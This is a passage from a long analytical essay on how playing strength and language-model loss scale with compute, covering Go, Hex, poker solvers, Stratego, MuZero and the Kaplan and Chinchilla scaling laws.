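In their 2021 debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far these programs broke from the earlier trend. Christiano first measured the gap between players in stones, meaning the number of extra stones the weaker Go player needs at the start for an even game. Citing a graph from before AlphaGo, he said that programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. He estimated that the AlphaGo of 2015 was four or five stones stronger than the best program of 2012, with about one stone due to more run-time compute, and that AlphaZero was another eight stones stronger. (He called the program AlphaZero, but the chart he cited is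 from the AlphaGo Zero paper.) By his estimate, this later program was seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. He attributed about three of those stones to compute and suggested the program was perhaps six years ahead of schedule.

Yudkowsky doubted the measure and suspected that someone had searched in hindsight for a unit that made progress look predictable. He thought Elo was the obvious choice, and asked what the chess record would look like in pawn handicaps. He also wondered whether the programs of 2012 had earned their amateur ranks under unusually favourable conditions.

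Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed difference in Elo, about 230 points on DeepMind's conversion, and that the graph dated from 2014. But he then corrected his estimate. AlphaZero was about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 program, and earlier programs had gained roughly 200 points a year, so it represented 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead. He attributed at least two of those years to better hardware during play and noted that self-play exaggerates differences at the top. He first suggested seven to nine years, then settled on about ten as his best guess.

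Counting in Elo points, as Yudkowsky had wanted, therefore made the break look larger. Ten years is also AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial jump, and the chess record never reached it.

Yudkowsky's doubt about the early ranks was also reasonable. According to Wikipedia, the program Zen earned a 5 dan rank, a strong amateur level, in 2011 by playing games at 15 seconds per move on a 26-core cluster. It might have ranked lower in slower games, where people have time to find its weaknesses. In that case, the 2012 starting point was too high and the later jump was even larger.

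Games against professionals offer a rough check. Zen beat a 9-dan professional with a five-stone handicap in 2012, and computer-go.info's *Past computer-computer results* records that it beat another with three stones in March 2016. That suggests a gain of no more than about two stones in four years, slower than Christiano's trend. In the same month, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a handicap. These are only a few games against different opponents, but they are consistent with AlphaGo being several stones ahead of its nearest rival.

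### Smooth in compute or smooth in time?

Go programs clearly did not improve smoothly over time. Whether they improved smoothly with compute depends on which compute is counted. In the five-domain study, a tenfold increase in run-time compute was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points in Go, though compute accounted for only 49% of the variation. At that rate, a gain of 3,200 points would require thirteen tenfold increases. No computer available in 2017 was ten trillion times as fast as Zen's cluster, so the jump also broke the relationship between strength and run-time compute.

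The effect of training compute on playing strength is hard to judge because earlier Go programs had used so little of it. AlphaGo Zero may have followed a smooth curve of strength against training compute that nobody could have plotted beforehand. After about 36 hours of training, it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, so even a smooth curve could look like a jump in the yearly ratings. To find out whether such a curve exists, researchers need to train many programs in the same way with different amounts of compute.

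### Jones's experiment in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this with Hex. Players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has perfect information and exact rules, and experimenters can make it harder by enlarging the board. Jones trained about 200 networks by the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer of one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 versions during training and had them play one another. To fix the top of the scale, he used a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

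For each board size, he then found the highest rating that any version had reached with a given amount of training compute. These best results form what he calls the compute frontier. The frontier starts flat at the level of random play, rises in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute, and levels off at perfect play. In the rising part, his fitted formula is

Elo = 510 × log10(training compute) − 430 × board size − 4400,

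where board size is the length of a side and zero Elo means perfect play. Ten times the training compute therefore adds about 500 points. Adding one row and one column lowers the rating by 430 points for the same compute, and reaching perfect play takes about seven times as much. Frontiers fitted to small boards also predicted the results on larger ones. Jones had looked for sudden rises that might indicate that a network had discovered some key idea, but he found none.

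According to Jones, a program with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two-thirds of the time, though the fitted slope implies about 70%. He compares this with a game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, a model he learned about from Christiano. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. In this game, each tenfold increase in compute adds exactly 400 Elo. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the same slope as a baseline for what a system gains just from making more independent attempts. The random-number game has no game tree, so a straight line on an Elo chart isn't evidence that a program is looking further ahead.

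Jones also varied the amount of search during play on the 9×9 board, from one position to 512. With ten times the training compute, a program could reach the same strength using about a fifteenth of the run-time compute, until no search was left to remove. Suppose a program uses a million units of compute in training and 150 units per move. If training it with ten million units reduces the compute per move to 10 units, the savings make up for the extra nine million after about 64,000 moves. Jones was surprised that the trade was so even, because search had seemed to need much less compute than training. He suggests that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them.

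Jones's results support the idea that AlphaGo Zero improved quickly but along a smooth curve. On the 9×9 board, the fitted line climbs from random to perfect play as training compute increases about 4,000-fold, yet one graphics card could reach perfect play in under three hours. A forecaster could predict the result on a larger board from the compute used, but only after somebody had found the method and tried it on smaller boards. Jones himself thought the smoothness might be peculiar to Hex, which may be an unusually regular game.

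### Other games and other slopes

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained networks of different sizes to play two more games: Connect Four, which allows at most seven moves on a turn, and Pentago, which allows up to 288. In both, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 220 Elo points until the programs approached perfect play. A program with twice its opponent's training compute would therefore win about 59% of the time. The number of available moves apparently had little effect on the Elo gain.

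Yet the slope in Hex was more than twice as steep, although all three experiments used the AlphaZero method. Neumann and Gros don't know why. The games may differ in some important way, or it may matter that Jones varied both the depth and the width of his networks while they varied only the width. A forecaster therefore can't use a log-linear curve in one game to predict how fast strength will rise in another. Neumann and Gros also estimate that DeepMind could have trained stronger programs with the same compute by using networks up to a hundred times larger, if their results carry over to Go and chess. That is a large assumption, since DeepMind used a different kind of network and much harder games.

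The choice of measure can affect how smooth progress looks. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) covers tasks with no opponent, where a program's average score may not rise smoothly with compute. The researchers compared pairs of programs as if they had played a match, calculated Elo ratings, and fitted a log-linear curve to the ratings. This makes different tasks easier to compare, but the original scores may still change suddenly, and users may care more about those scores.

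In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) looked for the cause of the smooth curves. In games played by their Connect Four and Pentago programs, the nth most common position appeared roughly 1/n as often as the most common one. This is close to the pattern in the earlier learning example, where each tenfold increase in examples gave about the same gain. The networks were also more accurate on common positions than on rare ones. Random play produced a similar distribution, which suggests that the pattern comes from the way the game tree branches. Every game passes through the same few openings, while later positions are spread across many branches.

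In checkers and Oware, a relative of kalah, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The Oware programs had not reached perfect play, since networks trained with different settings did better. Neumann and Gros suggest that the decline comes from how these games end. Many lines of play lead to a small set of similar final positions, so those positions appear unusually often in training. The larger networks became more accurate on them but less accurate on the early positions that matter more for winning. The decline occurred in checkers even though the game has perfect information and exact rules, and simple piece counts score its positions reasonably well.

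## Poker, where information is hidden

In chess, Go and Hex, both players see the whole position. Poker has equally exact rules and clear results, but each player holds cards that the other can't see. These hidden cards are a bigger obstacle than chance alone. A program can average over the possible rolls of a die, but it can't average over an opponent's cards in the same way, because their likelihood depends on how the opponent would play each possible hand.

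### Why a bluff has no fixed value

Suppose there is £100 in the pot and Ann is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand. Only she knows which. She can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet £100. If she bets, Ben can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in £100, and the better hand takes everything. Ann always bets her winning hands. Her average gain depends on how often she bets her losing ones.

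| Ann bluffs with | Gain if Ben always folds | Gain if Ben always calls |
|---|---|---|
| None of her losing hands | £50 | £100 |
| Half of them | £75 | £75 |
| All of them | £100 | £50 |

A bluff earns Ann £100 if Ben folds and loses her £100 if he calls, so its value depends on how often he calls. Whether he should call depends on how often she bluffs. Ann can guarantee herself an average of £75 by bluffing with half of her losing hands, and Ben can keep her from averaging more than that by calling half of her bets. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays the same.

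Minimax search fails in this game because it treats Ben as though he could see Ann's cards. His best reply to a bluff is to call, so minimax would score every bluff at −£100, and Ann would never bluff. Ben could then fold whenever she bet, which would limit her to £50. In the *Noam Brown* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, the creator of Libratus contrasts poker with chess, where an opening is equally good however often a player chooses it.

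The right play can even depend on a part of the game that the players never reached. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a game in which only the first player sees how a coin has landed. That player can either sell the coin, gaining 50 cents if it shows heads and paying 50 cents if it shows tails, or let the second player guess how it landed. The second player wins $1 for a correct guess and loses $1 for a wrong one, and does best by guessing heads 25% of the time. Swapping the two sale payoffs changes the best strategy to guessing heads 75% of the time, even though the payoffs for guessing stay the same. A chess program needs only the current position to choose a move, but a program playing this game also has to consider what the first player could have earned by selling.

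### Exploitability and counterfactual regret

Poker researchers often measure a strategy by its exploitability, which is how much less it earns against a perfect opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. In the bluffing game, never bluffing has an exploitability of £25, because Ben can hold Ann to £50 instead of £75. Elo ratings can mislead because they depend on which opponents play. In rock, paper, scissors, someone who always plays rock can earn a high rating as long as no opponent plays paper. Exploitability doesn't depend on who plays, but calculating it requires finding the perfect reply, which is feasible only in fairly small games. It also doesn't show how much a strategy would win from weak players.

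The standard way to find strategies with low exploitability is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which a program plays both sides and adjusts its choices:

1. It starts with an arbitrary strategy, such as choosing every action equally often.
2. At each decision, it calculates what each action would have earned against the opponent's current strategy and subtracts what its own mixture of actions earned. The difference is the regret for that action. Decisions count for more if chance and the opponent make them more likely to arise.
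3. It adds the new regrets to a running total for each action.
4. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals and avoids those with negative ones.
5. After many rounds, it averages the strategies it has used.

Suppose Ann and Ben both begin at random. Ann bets half of her winning hands and half of her losing ones, so calling earns Ben £50 on average. Folding earns him nothing, and his mixture of the two earns £25. His regret is +25 for calling and −25 for folding, so in the second round he always calls. Ann's bluffs now lose £100 each, so in the third round she stops bluffing. Ben's calls then lose £100 each, and he starts to fold. Each player keeps overshooting, but their average strategies approach the equilibrium.

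In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, researchers have proved an upper limit on exploitability that falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Ten times as many rounds therefore reduce the limit to about a third. This is a power law, which forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) reports results for a small poker game that levelled off instead. It attributes this to dividing the game into parts, because extra rounds in one part could not remove the errors from the others. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a program that estimates values partway through a hand, and proves a limit with a second term for errors in those estimates, which more rounds don't reduce.

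With counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), more calculation is guaranteed to improve play, which is not true of minimax in chess. But the guarantee applies only if the program can work through the whole game, and most forms of poker are too large for that.

Solvers could soon handle far bigger games, largely because of better algorithms. Linear programming, the best method for over a decade, could solve games with about 10^8 states, according to *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009). Within about three years, new methods raised this to 10^12, a 10,000-fold increase that far exceeded the gain in computer speed. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, which fixes the size of each bet, was still larger, with about 10^18 states.

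Researchers essentially solved that game in 2015 with a variant called CFR+, which *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) credits to a hobbyist, Tammelin. CFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero after each round, so an action that did badly early on can quickly come back into use. It also gives later rounds more weight in the average. According to *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024), a perfect opponent would win an average of 0.986 big blinds (compulsory bets) per thousand hands against the 2015 solution.

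### When a finer model plays worse

No-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount they have, has about 10^161 decision points. Programmers therefore solved a smaller model, called an abstraction, which treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. They expected extra compute to improve their programs by letting them solve larger models, which they assumed would give better strategies. Waugh and colleagues showed that a larger model does not always give a better strategy.

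The tests used Leduc hold'em, a game played with six cards and small enough for exact calculations. In one test, each player started with 12 chips, and both players' models included the same few bets.

| Bets in the model | Exploitability, in thousandths of a bet per hand |
|---|---|
| All remaining chips | 238.0 |
| The size of the pot, or all remaining chips | 373.3 |
| Half the pot, the pot, or all remaining chips | 185.4 |
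| Half the pot, the pot, twice the pot, or all remaining chips | 94.0 |

Adding a second bet made the strategy more than 50% more exploitable, while adding further bets made it less exploitable. Distinguishing more cards could also make it worse. Exploitability was 272.2 when both players' models treated jacks and queens as the same private card, and 359.9 when the models separated them. An abstract game can have several equilibria, but the solver's choice among them explains little of this increase, because even the least exploitable equilibrium in the finer model scored 357.7.

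A simple game shows how this can happen. In a coarse model, the player has only action B, the opponent has only one reply, and the player earns 5. A finer model adds action A, which earns 8 against that reply, so the player switches to A. But the real opponent has a second reply, against which A earns 0 and B earns 6. A looked better only because the model left out that reply. Waugh and colleagues proved that refining a player's own options cannot make the strategy more exploitable if the model includes everything the opponent can do. In large games, such a model is usually too big to solve.

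They also noted that, roughly speaking, the program with the largest model had won the computer poker competition each year. That doesn't contradict their results, because the other entrants may not have found the weaknesses that a perfect opponent would. Later experiments with Texas hold'em generally found that finer models did better in matches and against worst-case opponents. Like the pathology in Nau's game trees, abstraction pathologies are real, but they did not stop poker programs from improving.

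### What search added

In 2015 a team from Carnegie Mellon University played its program Claudico against four leading professionals. Claudico lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026). In a TED talk captioned by VoiceTube, Brown says the program had practised on almost a trillion hands, using thousands of processors for about three months. It made each decision in about 10 milliseconds, while the professionals sometimes thought for minutes. Brown then tested whether letting a program think would help, and says that 20 seconds of thinking in a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer.

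The obvious way to search in poker, which Brown and Sandholm call unsafe, is to assume that both players have followed the precomputed strategy so far, work out which hidden cards are likely, and solve the rest of the hand in more detail. In their coin game, suppose the precomputed strategy has the first player let the second player guess on three-quarters of heads and half of tails. The coin is then heads 60% of the time when the second player guesses, so the search result is to always guess heads. The first player can exploit this by selling the coin whenever it lands heads and winning $1 whenever it lands tails. Ganzfried and Sandholm had also shown that solving the end of a game separately can produce highly exploitable strategies.

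A safer search lets the opponent, in its calculation, leave this part of the game and collect what the precomputed strategy would have allowed. The new strategy then can't let the opponent earn more than the precomputed one did. Brown and Sandholm improved on this by also considering what the opponent gave up earlier in the hand, and by replacing some of the guaranteed values with estimates.

They tested these methods on Turn Hold'em, a smaller version of no-limit hold'em. At the last deal, each sequence of bets leads to about 55 million different situations, which the precomputed strategy sorted into 200, 2,000 or 20,000 groups. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

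| Groups | No search | Unsafe search | Best of the newer methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 684.6 | 130.4 | 113.3 |
| 2,000 | 465.1 | 86.0 | 83.2 |
| 20,000 | 345.5 | 79.3 | 70.7 |

With search, the smallest model was only a third as exploitable as the largest model without it. In his 2026 slides, Brown credits this paper for his chart of scaling in a "medium-sized poker game", so these results are probably the source of his figure of 100,000. But they cover only a hundredfold range of model sizes. To match the smallest model with search, a model without it would need about 9,000 times as many groups if each further tenfold increase removed the same amount of exploitability as the last, or about 560,000 times as many if each removed the same proportion. Brown's figure lies between these estimates, but if it comes from this table, it is an extrapolation from a reduced game. The number of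 groups is also only a rough measure of compute.

The result also depended on the search method. In another reduced game, a strategy with 30,000 groups had an exploitability of 41.4. Unsafe search raised this to 396.8, while the best newer method reduced it to 8.8.

Libratus used the safer methods in January 2017. According to the Lex Fridman interview, it played the first half of each hand from its precomputed strategy, then searched to the end. It beat four professionals over 120,000 hands. According to Brown's talk, the betting odds had been about 4 to 1 against it, and they were still about even after it had won for three days. Libratus did much better than Claudico, which had lost, but the precomputed strategy had changed too, so we can't tell from the match how much of the improvement came from search.

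Carnegie Mellon University says that Libratus used around 15 million core hours to develop its strategy and 1,400 processor cores during play. Its successor Pluribus needed 12,400 core hours and 28 cores, or about 1/1,200 of the training and a fiftieth of the hardware during play. The Pluribus paper, as quoted in *Let’s Read*, estimates that the training would have cost about $144 on rented computers. Yet Pluribus played against five opponents at once, and Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, describe it as stronger than top professionals. (With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player against losing, so they had to rely on match results.)

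Searching only a few moves ahead accounted for much of the computation saved during play. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains how to do this safely enough, by letting the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand. In one experiment, searching to the end would have meant solving a game about 10,000 times larger for only a slightly better strategy.

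### Stratego and Generals.io

AlphaZero's combination of search and training did not carry over directly to poker, because it assigns each position a single value. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) introduced ReBeL, which expands each position to include the players' beliefs about what is hidden. Its networks learn values for these expanded positions through self-play. ReBeL provably approaches an equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and it becomes similar to AlphaZero when nothing is hidden.

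Methods that keep track of every possible hand are practical in hold'em, where there are only 1,326 possible two-card hands. Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10^33 possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that samples likely arrangements instead of tracking them all. One network proposes moves and another predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The search plays out each candidate move on a set of predicted boards, then makes one small adjustment to the probabilities of playing the available moves.

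Ataraxos beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer at Stratego with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Search added fairly little to its strength. Choosing a move directly from the network took about 0.004 seconds on an H100, an Nvidia AI processor, and gave an Elo rating of 2095. The smallest search took 0.26 seconds and reached 2169, and the one used against Niemeijer took 1.26 seconds and reached 2218. About 300 times the run-time compute therefore added 123 points, whereas search added 2,130 to AlphaGo Zero's network. Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo can understate differences in Stratego because good players have to randomise. They also say their search is of limited benefit because it makes only one adjustment, so a better method might gain more from extra compute.

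A badly designed search made the program much worse. Removing the part that kept the new probabilities close to the network's original ones lowered its rating to 1733, at the same 1.26 seconds per move. The search was exploiting quirks in its own network that other opponents did not share.

In Barrage Stratego, which uses eight pieces a side, the network without search scored 55% against Niemeijer over 50 games. With search, it scored 67% over another 50. An improvement was expected, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Niemeijer also had time to learn the program's style before the second match.

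The training costs suggest that compute alone does not explain success. DeepMind's earlier program DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 at the 2023 world championship, but lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, compared with less than $8,000 for Ataraxos. Ataraxos is much stronger but used about 1/500 of the compute. They attribute its success to a faster simulator and to a training method that starts with large changes and makes smaller ones as play improves.

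Search during play isn't always necessary, either. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network to play a strategy game that hides much of the map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, apparently without searching.

### Measured curves and landmark programs

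None of these studies trained many programs by one method with different amounts of compute, as Jones did for Hex. Sokota and colleagues come closest. When they stopped spreading the training across several processors, the program's rating followed a similar path but was substantially lower. They trained each version once.

The best poker measurements are of exploitability in reduced games, and they show that a fixed method can improve with more rounds of CFR, a larger model or a suitable search. They don't establish that playing strength rises log-linearly with compute at a rate like that of chess. The famous matches don't establish it either, because the programs differed in method as well as compute. Someone who compared only DeepNash and Ataraxos might even conclude that extra training makes a program weaker. The amount of training that search can replace also varies. In Brown's poker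 example, 20 seconds of search replaced an enormous increase in training, while in Hex the trade was nearly even.

In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Brown said the ways of using extra computation in poker and Go had always been "relatively domain specific". Researchers had to invent a new kind of search before poker programs could benefit from more computing time during play, much as Go programmers had needed Monte Carlo tree search.

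The programs for Stratego and Generals.io, like the chess networks, still needed an exact simulator for training. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, trained on a simulator built to make about 10 million board updates a second. Straka and colleagues built one for Generals.io that can produce over 40 million frames a second. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to be practical for other decisions "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

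## Language models and other systems without exact rules

For most work outside games, nobody can write a simulator like those behind the Stratego and Generals.io programs, and critics of the chess record expect extra compute to help much less with such work. DeepMind's MuZero is a convenient first test of this view because it plays the same board games as AlphaZero but has to learn what its moves will lead to.

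### Looking ahead without the rules

AlphaZero's search relied on the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), replaced all of this with a neural network in three parts. The first part turns the board or screen into a set of numbers. The second takes those numbers and a possible move, and predicts the numbers for the next situation and any points scored. The third estimates which move to play next and how well the game will go. MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search on these sets of numbers instead of on board positions.

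During training, MuZero compares its predictions with what happened over the next five moves. The numbers it uses to represent a position don't have to describe the board, so the network can ignore anything that doesn't affect the choice of move, the points or the result. Stein's robot similarly ignored the colour of the tiles, but an engineer had to find that abstraction, while MuZero learned its own through training.

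MuZero did without exact rules only while looking ahead. It still depended on them for training, because it learned from real games in which an ordinary program carried out the moves and determined the winner.

MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games and beat R2D2, the best earlier program, in 42 of them.

Schrittwieser and colleagues then gave the trained program more time to search. In Go, it had trained with 800 simulations per move, which took about a tenth of a second. It played better with longer searches, up to a hundred times that length, and was as strong as AlphaZero, which used the real rules, when both searched for the same time. In Atari, where it had trained with 50 simulations, its average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and declined a little.

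The Go result counts against the argument that small prediction errors make deep search useless. MuZero's errors in Go were evidently much rarer than the one in twenty assumed in the earlier calculation, or they seldom affected its choice of move. The Atari result seems to fit the critics' argument better, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate there. But MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing its network's first choice, as the searchless chess programs do. Search may therefore have had little room to improve its play.

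### How much planning added in eight tasks

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues compared these explanations in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), using eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small maze game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and three tasks in which the program controls a simulated body. MuZero normally uses its search to choose actions during training, to produce better moves for its network to imitate, and to choose actions during testing. The researchers switched off each of these uses separately. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full program.

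| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead while learning) | 46.7% |
| Only to produce moves to imitate | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes in training | 90.3% |
| For both, and also when tested | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Searching at test time was crucial in only two tasks: Go, and Acrobot, where the program swings up a jointed pendulum. In a separate comparison that left out Go, searching at test time added 7.4 percentage points over not searching. Raising the number of simulations to 625, at least twelve times the usual number, lowered the median score by 4.7 points.

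If the learned model's errors were the main obstacle, replacing the model with the real simulator should have removed it. Hamrick and colleagues tried this with 25, 125 and 625 simulations, and the median gain over the usual set-up was only about two points. The main exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled with 625 simulations. That gain may be inflated, because the simulator included information that the screen didn't show, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

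The missing rules therefore explain little of the difference between Go and the other tasks, and unreliable evaluation explains more. When the researchers replaced Monte Carlo tree search with a search that tried every sequence of actions to a fixed depth, performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. The network's estimates were apparently unreliable for actions it would rarely choose, and an exhaustive search visits many such actions and picks whichever has the highest estimate. Go programmers before 2006 had the same problem, because they had perfect rules but no reliable way to tell which positions were good.

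Search did not make up for a lack of training either. Agents trained on only a few Minipacman mazes did better on unfamiliar ones if they could search with the real simulator. But their scores levelled off far below what training on those mazes would have achieved, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

Hamrick and colleagues warn that popular test tasks may not demand much sophisticated reasoning, which is a fair reason not to conclude that planning is useless outside board games. It also means a program can become very good at some tasks, including ones that seem to need planning, while gaining almost nothing from more run-time compute.

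### Scaling laws for language models

Language models have no rules to search with, because nobody knows rules that determine what a person will write next. Developers train the models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. A model's loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. An average loss of 3 corresponds to choosing evenly among about 20 tokens, and a loss of 2 to choosing among about 7.

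Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how this loss falls with training compute. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, on up to 23 billion tokens. When they divided the compute well between a larger model and more text, the loss followed a power law:

loss = (constant / compute)^0.050.

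Ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%, a factor of 10^−0.05. This relation held over eight orders of magnitude, so a hundred million times the compute reduced the loss by about 60%. The shape of the network mattered very little by comparison.

This is strong evidence that performance can improve smoothly with more compute even without a game tree. But the curve measures progress on a task that, like chess, gives clear results. The next token in the training text shows exactly how good each prediction was, so the program gets feedback at every step, more often than a chess player does.

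Kaplan and colleagues mistakenly recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Training normally makes smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all its models and judged shorter training by the loss partway through, before the final small adjustments, which made shorter training look worse than it was.

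Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with a separate term for each limitation. With N as the number of parameters and D as the number of training tokens,

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The 1.69 is their estimate of the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model could remove. To test the new division, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The losses below are the formula's predictions for both models.

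| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.99 | 1.94 |

By this formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would only have reached 1.94. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, as the formula predicted. For two years developers had been following a smooth curve that looked accurate but was not the best one available. Like the straight line in chess, progress in language models has come from both more compute and better ideas about how to use it.

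The two laws also make different predictions about larger training runs. If the loss starts at 1.94 and compute increases tenfold, Kaplan's law predicts a loss of about 1.73. The later formula predicts about 1.86, because only the part of the loss above 1.69 can shrink, by about 30% for each tenfold increase in compute. (The teams used different collections of text, so the comparison is only illustrative.) Both laws fit their own data well but diverge when extended beyond it. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that projections from very small models differed from those based on larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted their formula to lower-compute training runs and used it to predict the loss of runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The predictions became less accurate as the gap in compute widened.

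Nobody has established why the loss follows a power law. The earlier learning example depended on patterns whose frequency fell in a particular way, and words in ordinary language have roughly that distribution. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power laws for small transformers trained to predict random walks on a network of 8,000 randomly connected points. Neither the walks nor the network contained a power law, so patterns with that distribution can't be the only cause.

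### Why smooth loss can hide uneven abilities

People use language models to write programs and answer questions, and few users care about the average loss. A smooth fall in loss can produce an abrupt rise in a useful ability. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the chance of a mistake on each step, from 40% to 20%, then 10%, then 5%. The chance of completing all ten steps correctly rises from 0.6% to 11%, then 35%, then 60%. Someone who tested only the first model might conclude that such models could not do the task.

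Averaging can also hide large improvements in rarely used skills. If a skill affects only one token in 10,000, a model could go from a loss of 3 on those tokens to perfect prediction, and its average loss would fall by only 0.0003, too little to notice on a graph.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often language models' performance on downstream tasks improves predictably as their loss falls. Performance improved smoothly on only 18 (39%) of 46 tasks from an earlier study. On the others, it sometimes got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

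Small changes in the set-up could alter the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used a different number of answer choices. The ranking of two collections of training text on a reading test also reversed when researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web pages.

The 39% probably overstates how irregular abilities are. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the models in one study showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but a trend appeared in a study with a wider range of models. The models in the first study had at most a billion parameters, and very small models may simply be guessing. Some jumps also disappear when researchers use a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, though *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from later work that others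 remain.

Some of the irregularity may be predictable with more information than the average loss provides. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts results on 66 tasks from the losses on individual tokens, and reports that the network did 44% better than a standard curve based on the average loss. It also notes that scores averaged over many tasks do improve smoothly.

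That last point makes the comparison with chess fairer, because an Elo rating is also an average over many games in which openings, tactics and endgames all contribute. A chess program may suddenly acquire a skill, as a beginner does on learning to checkmate with king and rook, but its rating would rise only slightly. The chess record therefore supports expecting smooth progress in broad averages of language models' abilities, but it is much weaker evidence about when a model will first be able to do a particular job.

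### When the better model used less training compute

Kaplan and Hoffmann studied pre-training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, which is called post-training. Post-training used to take little compute, so pre-training compute was a fair measure of the total. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each new GPT model from OpenAI usually used about 100 times as much compute as the last.

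GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI systems, says this is because OpenAI chose to expand post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 still set a record on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, something GPT-4.5 had never done.

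*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, estimates that GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, improved by at least as much as scaling laws implied. The trend was estimated from eight Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months of one another, so differences in method should matter little. Josh You, an Epoch analyst quoted by Transformer, believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from its competitor Anthropic and regarded this as a disaster. The model could disappoint OpenAI without falling below the trend because developers had found cheaper ways to improve models at other stages of training.

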